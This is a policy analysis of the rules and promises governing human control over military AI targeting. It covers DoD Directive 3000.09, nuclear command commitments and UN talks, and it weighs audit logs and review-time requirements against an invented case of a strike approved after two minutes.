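The main US rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

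The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and it sets conditions for developing and using such weapons. A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* nonetheless cited the directive to claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

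For most autonomous weapons, the directive requires approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before forces receive the weapon. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from this review, and the deputy defence secretary can waive it for urgent military need. The rules bind only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that they do not apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in drone strikes abroad.

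Most decision-support software also falls outside the directive, which excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A program that summarises reports would normally be excluded. The directive requires weapons to use data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain, but it sets no such standard for the summary in the invented case.

It is less clear whether the directive covers targeting software. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that point out possible targets to an operator or rank selected targets. If a headquarters' targeting program counted as part of a weapon system, the directive would apply to it but would not require the senior review. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap.

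CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still read the directive as a rule about drones and munitions, even though the software that directs them increasingly makes the important choices. It proposes a definition that covers any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would include a program that assigns drones to targets by itself, but would still exclude the summary, because the leader intervened by approving the strike.

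One clause of the directive does apply to the leader, requiring anyone who authorises the use of a semi-autonomous weapon to act "with appropriate care" and obey the law of war. A guided missile may well count as such a weapon. An investigator could argue that spending two minutes on an unchecked summary fell short of appropriate care, but the leader could disagree because the directive sets no minimum.

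The law of war provides a firmer basis for judging the approval, although its rules on attacks do not mention AI. If the building had stood there for years, somebody could have compared the summary with the reports, and approving the strike without this check would probably have broken the duty to verify targets, the same duty at issue after the Minab strike. If the target had been a launcher about to fire, there might have been only two minutes to decide.

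### The 2026 strategy and the limits suppliers set

Recent US policy puts more weight on adopting AI quickly. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its working methods around what current AI can do, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). That month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

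"Any lawful use" allows everything the law does not prohibit. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, told Congress that federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing a person without real human control. A supplier's contract could prohibit such uses where the law does not, but the new policy rules that out.

Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons led to its dispute with the Pentagon soon afterwards. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, further weakened suppliers' position. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block or disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate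 Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy, but can grant waivers for up to a year.

The government has a serious argument that soldiers could die if a company switched off their software during an operation, and that nobody elected the company. CSIS likewise wants the military to own the software that coordinates its drones, so that a chief executive cannot take it away. But the company that trained a model may know better than its users where the model fails, and a contract can set a limit years before Congress passes a law. Even so, Anthropic's terms would not have prevented the strike in the invented case, because a person approved it.

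The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review every year after that. In mid-September Oliverio still cited the 2023 text. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego had written to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a hurried revision that shortened testing or restricted commanders' judgment (Gallego, 2026). The memorandum calls for "controllable" AI and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary, an ability that staff can have without ever using it.

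### Promises about nuclear weapons

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea are not on their list. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need for human control over these decisions. Their statement is a political commitment and gives neither country a right to inspect the other's command system.

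If the strike in the invented case were nuclear, the leader would have kept this promise, because a person made the decision. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration made a more demanding promise, to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A summary that persuades a president to launch is surely critical to informing that decision, so if no person checked the summary, that would arguably break the Biden administration's promise. But a later administration can change the policy set out in a posture review.

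US law is narrower. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The principle applies to the steps after a decision, such as a crew turning its keys, and doesn't address how the president reaches that decision.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stricter draft. Liang reports that it would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, but the draft would not do that, or ban AI from writing the summary a president reads. In a speech to Nobel laureates, the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball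 warned that the speed AI makes possible may endanger human oversight of nuclear plans as well as of the decisions that rest on them.

UN General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but the votes show where governments stand. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions, for a resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI. It also asked governments for their views. A resolution a year later dealt directly with AI in nuclear command and passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Governments seem more willing to promise human control themselves than to let the Assembly define what it involves. The United States and Russia both say that humans will stay in control, but both voted against the second resolution.

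### Geneva and the two-minute approval

Talks on autonomous weapons have gone further towards common rules. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting them. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that experts have two years to write the text. Governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

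Even a binding text might not cover decision-support software, because these talks concern weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), written for separate UN discussions on military AI in general held in June, describes a wider problem of armed forces using AI to help decide whom to target, what force to use and how to weigh expected harm to civilians.

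| Rule or promise | Status | Does the two-minute approval break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Binding on states | Probably, if there was time to check |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding on the Defense Department | Only if the leader failed to take "appropriate care" |
| Seven states' nuclear promises | Political commitments | No, because a person decided |
| 2022 US promise on "informing" nuclear decisions | One administration's policy | Arguably, for a nuclear strike |
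| 2025 US defence act on nuclear decisions | Statement of policy | No, because it concerns how people carry out the decision |
| UN resolutions on military AI | Not binding | No |
| Geneva rules on autonomous weapons | Not yet written | No |

The strongest case against the leader therefore relies on a law that predates the software, and the case depends on what checking was feasible. To prove a breach, an investigator would need to know what the leader read, how long anyone spent on the evidence, and whether the strike could have waited, but few of these rules require anyone to record this information.

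### What a record could show

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The official hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses from universities, research institutes and human rights groups. One of them, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that a faster kill chain makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgment before a strike.

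Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, proposed asking less about how autonomous a system is and more about how it fails and whether anyone can audit its decisions. Small changes in input can greatly change a statistical AI system's output, and investigators may struggle to reconstruct why it made a recommendation. An audit needs a copy of what the software received and produced at the time, because rerunning the model may give a different answer.

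The Senate committee's draft would require weapons and other covered systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic", but a record of the software's logic does not show whether the leader examined it. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would help because most near misses went uncounted in the past, which weakens the history of earlier accidents.

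For that, the system would have to log which evidence each person opened and for how long. In the invented case, the log would show that a summary was open for two minutes and that nobody opened any of the 40 reports. The log would be more reliable than the leader's memory, given that some pilots in a simulator remembered checks they had never made. An officer can open a file without reading it, but a log could still clearly reveal the worst cases, in which nobody opened anything.

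The share of proposals that reviewers reject is easy to count, but a low share can mean either that reviewers are careless or that the software is good. Planting known errors in an exercise, as the Air Force trials could have done, would be more useful but would require a large sample. If reviewers catch all 20 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. They would have to catch about 300 in a row to show that they miss fewer than 1 percent. Planting false targets in a live system would be dangerous because somebody might strike one, so testers should use a copy that cannot send orders to weapons.

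A minimum review time would be simpler to enforce, and it might take less staff time than it seems. Ten minutes for each of the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran would have taken 167 hours, or seven teams working around the clock. But a minimum time wouldn't ensure that reviewers think, and telling students to verify did little to help them in the flight simulator. The rule would work better if the reviewer also had to record an answer to a specific question, such as when somebody last confirmed what the building was for.

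Another proposal would require evidence from an independent source. For a fixed target, a headquarters could require a recent, dated image that was not used in the summary. An inspector could later confirm this by tracing where the image and the summary came from. Central Command's greater use of public information since the Minab strike is a step toward this.

Some rules could limit the AI's summary, but a complete ban would be unrealistic. If the 40 reports averaged 500 words, they would take about 80 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and a leader with two minutes could read only one. Somebody or something has to shorten them, and human aides leave things out too. A narrower rule could forbid software from merging satellite and radar warnings into one score, or require every summary to list the reports that contradict it. A tester can check these rules on sample documents before a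 crisis.

Crisis hotlines are a backup for when these checks fail. Leaders can call the other side to ask whether a launch in an alarming summary was a test or an accident, or to admit a mistake by their own software before the other side responds. A call helps only if it reaches the right people in time and they believe it. Norway's notice in 1995 did not reach the right people in time. Hotlines will therefore help more in a crisis lasting hours than in the few minutes of a missile's flight.

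### Secrecy, rivals and emergencies

All these records would reveal how a military fights, so it has a reason to keep them secret. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes the Pentagon's reluctance to discuss the reviews it already conducts. One compromise would let cleared inspectors and members of Congress see the logs, while the public sees only summary figures, such as the typical review time. But these figures also carry some risk, because an enemy who knew how many targets a staff can check in an hour could try to overwhelm it with decoys.

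Domestic inspectors would need money and independence. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to confirm that systems work in realistic conditions, but Liang notes that the department's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

Verification between rivals is much harder. Even if an inspector confirmed that a rival's software waits for human approval, a technician could change the setting minutes after the inspector left. Governments could deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's logs with a neutral body, which would reveal later changes but not entries that were false from the start. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) nevertheless argues for cooperative agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Agreements that each side can partly check by observation, such as advance notice of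 missile tests, look more achievable than inspections of each other's software.

Fear of a faster rival makes governments reluctant to accept limits they cannot verify. "We absolutely have to stay ahead", Hegseth told senators in a hearing covered by Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). The White House memorandum accuses competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight. That fear is a good reason to be wary of a minimum review time, which slows one side whatever the other does. But a computer can keep logs without delaying anyone, so the fear is a poor argument against them. A military can also use logs to find where its own software fails, so it would gain from keeping them even if its rival kept none.

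Missile defence is the clearest case for acting without a review. In *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, a paper for NATO's command and control centre, Scherrenburg describes systems that respond by themselves once every component gives a green signal, which lets them handle more incoming threats than an operator could. Scherrenburg adds that such systems are risky in situations their designers did not foresee.

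Directive 3000.09 already makes a limited exception for such emergencies. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or mass attacks are exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them and the weapons engage equipment rather than people. The exception depends on the computer correctly distinguishing equipment from people, which the Patriot batteries failed to do in 2003 when they misidentified crewed aircraft as missiles.

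A minimum review time would need a similar exception for urgent targets, and hurried staff would be tempted to call ordinary targets urgent. The rule could require them to record a reason each time they used the exception. If a headquarters claimed it for 900 of its 1,000 targets, and most of those were buildings, an inspector would see the abuse without judging individual strikes.
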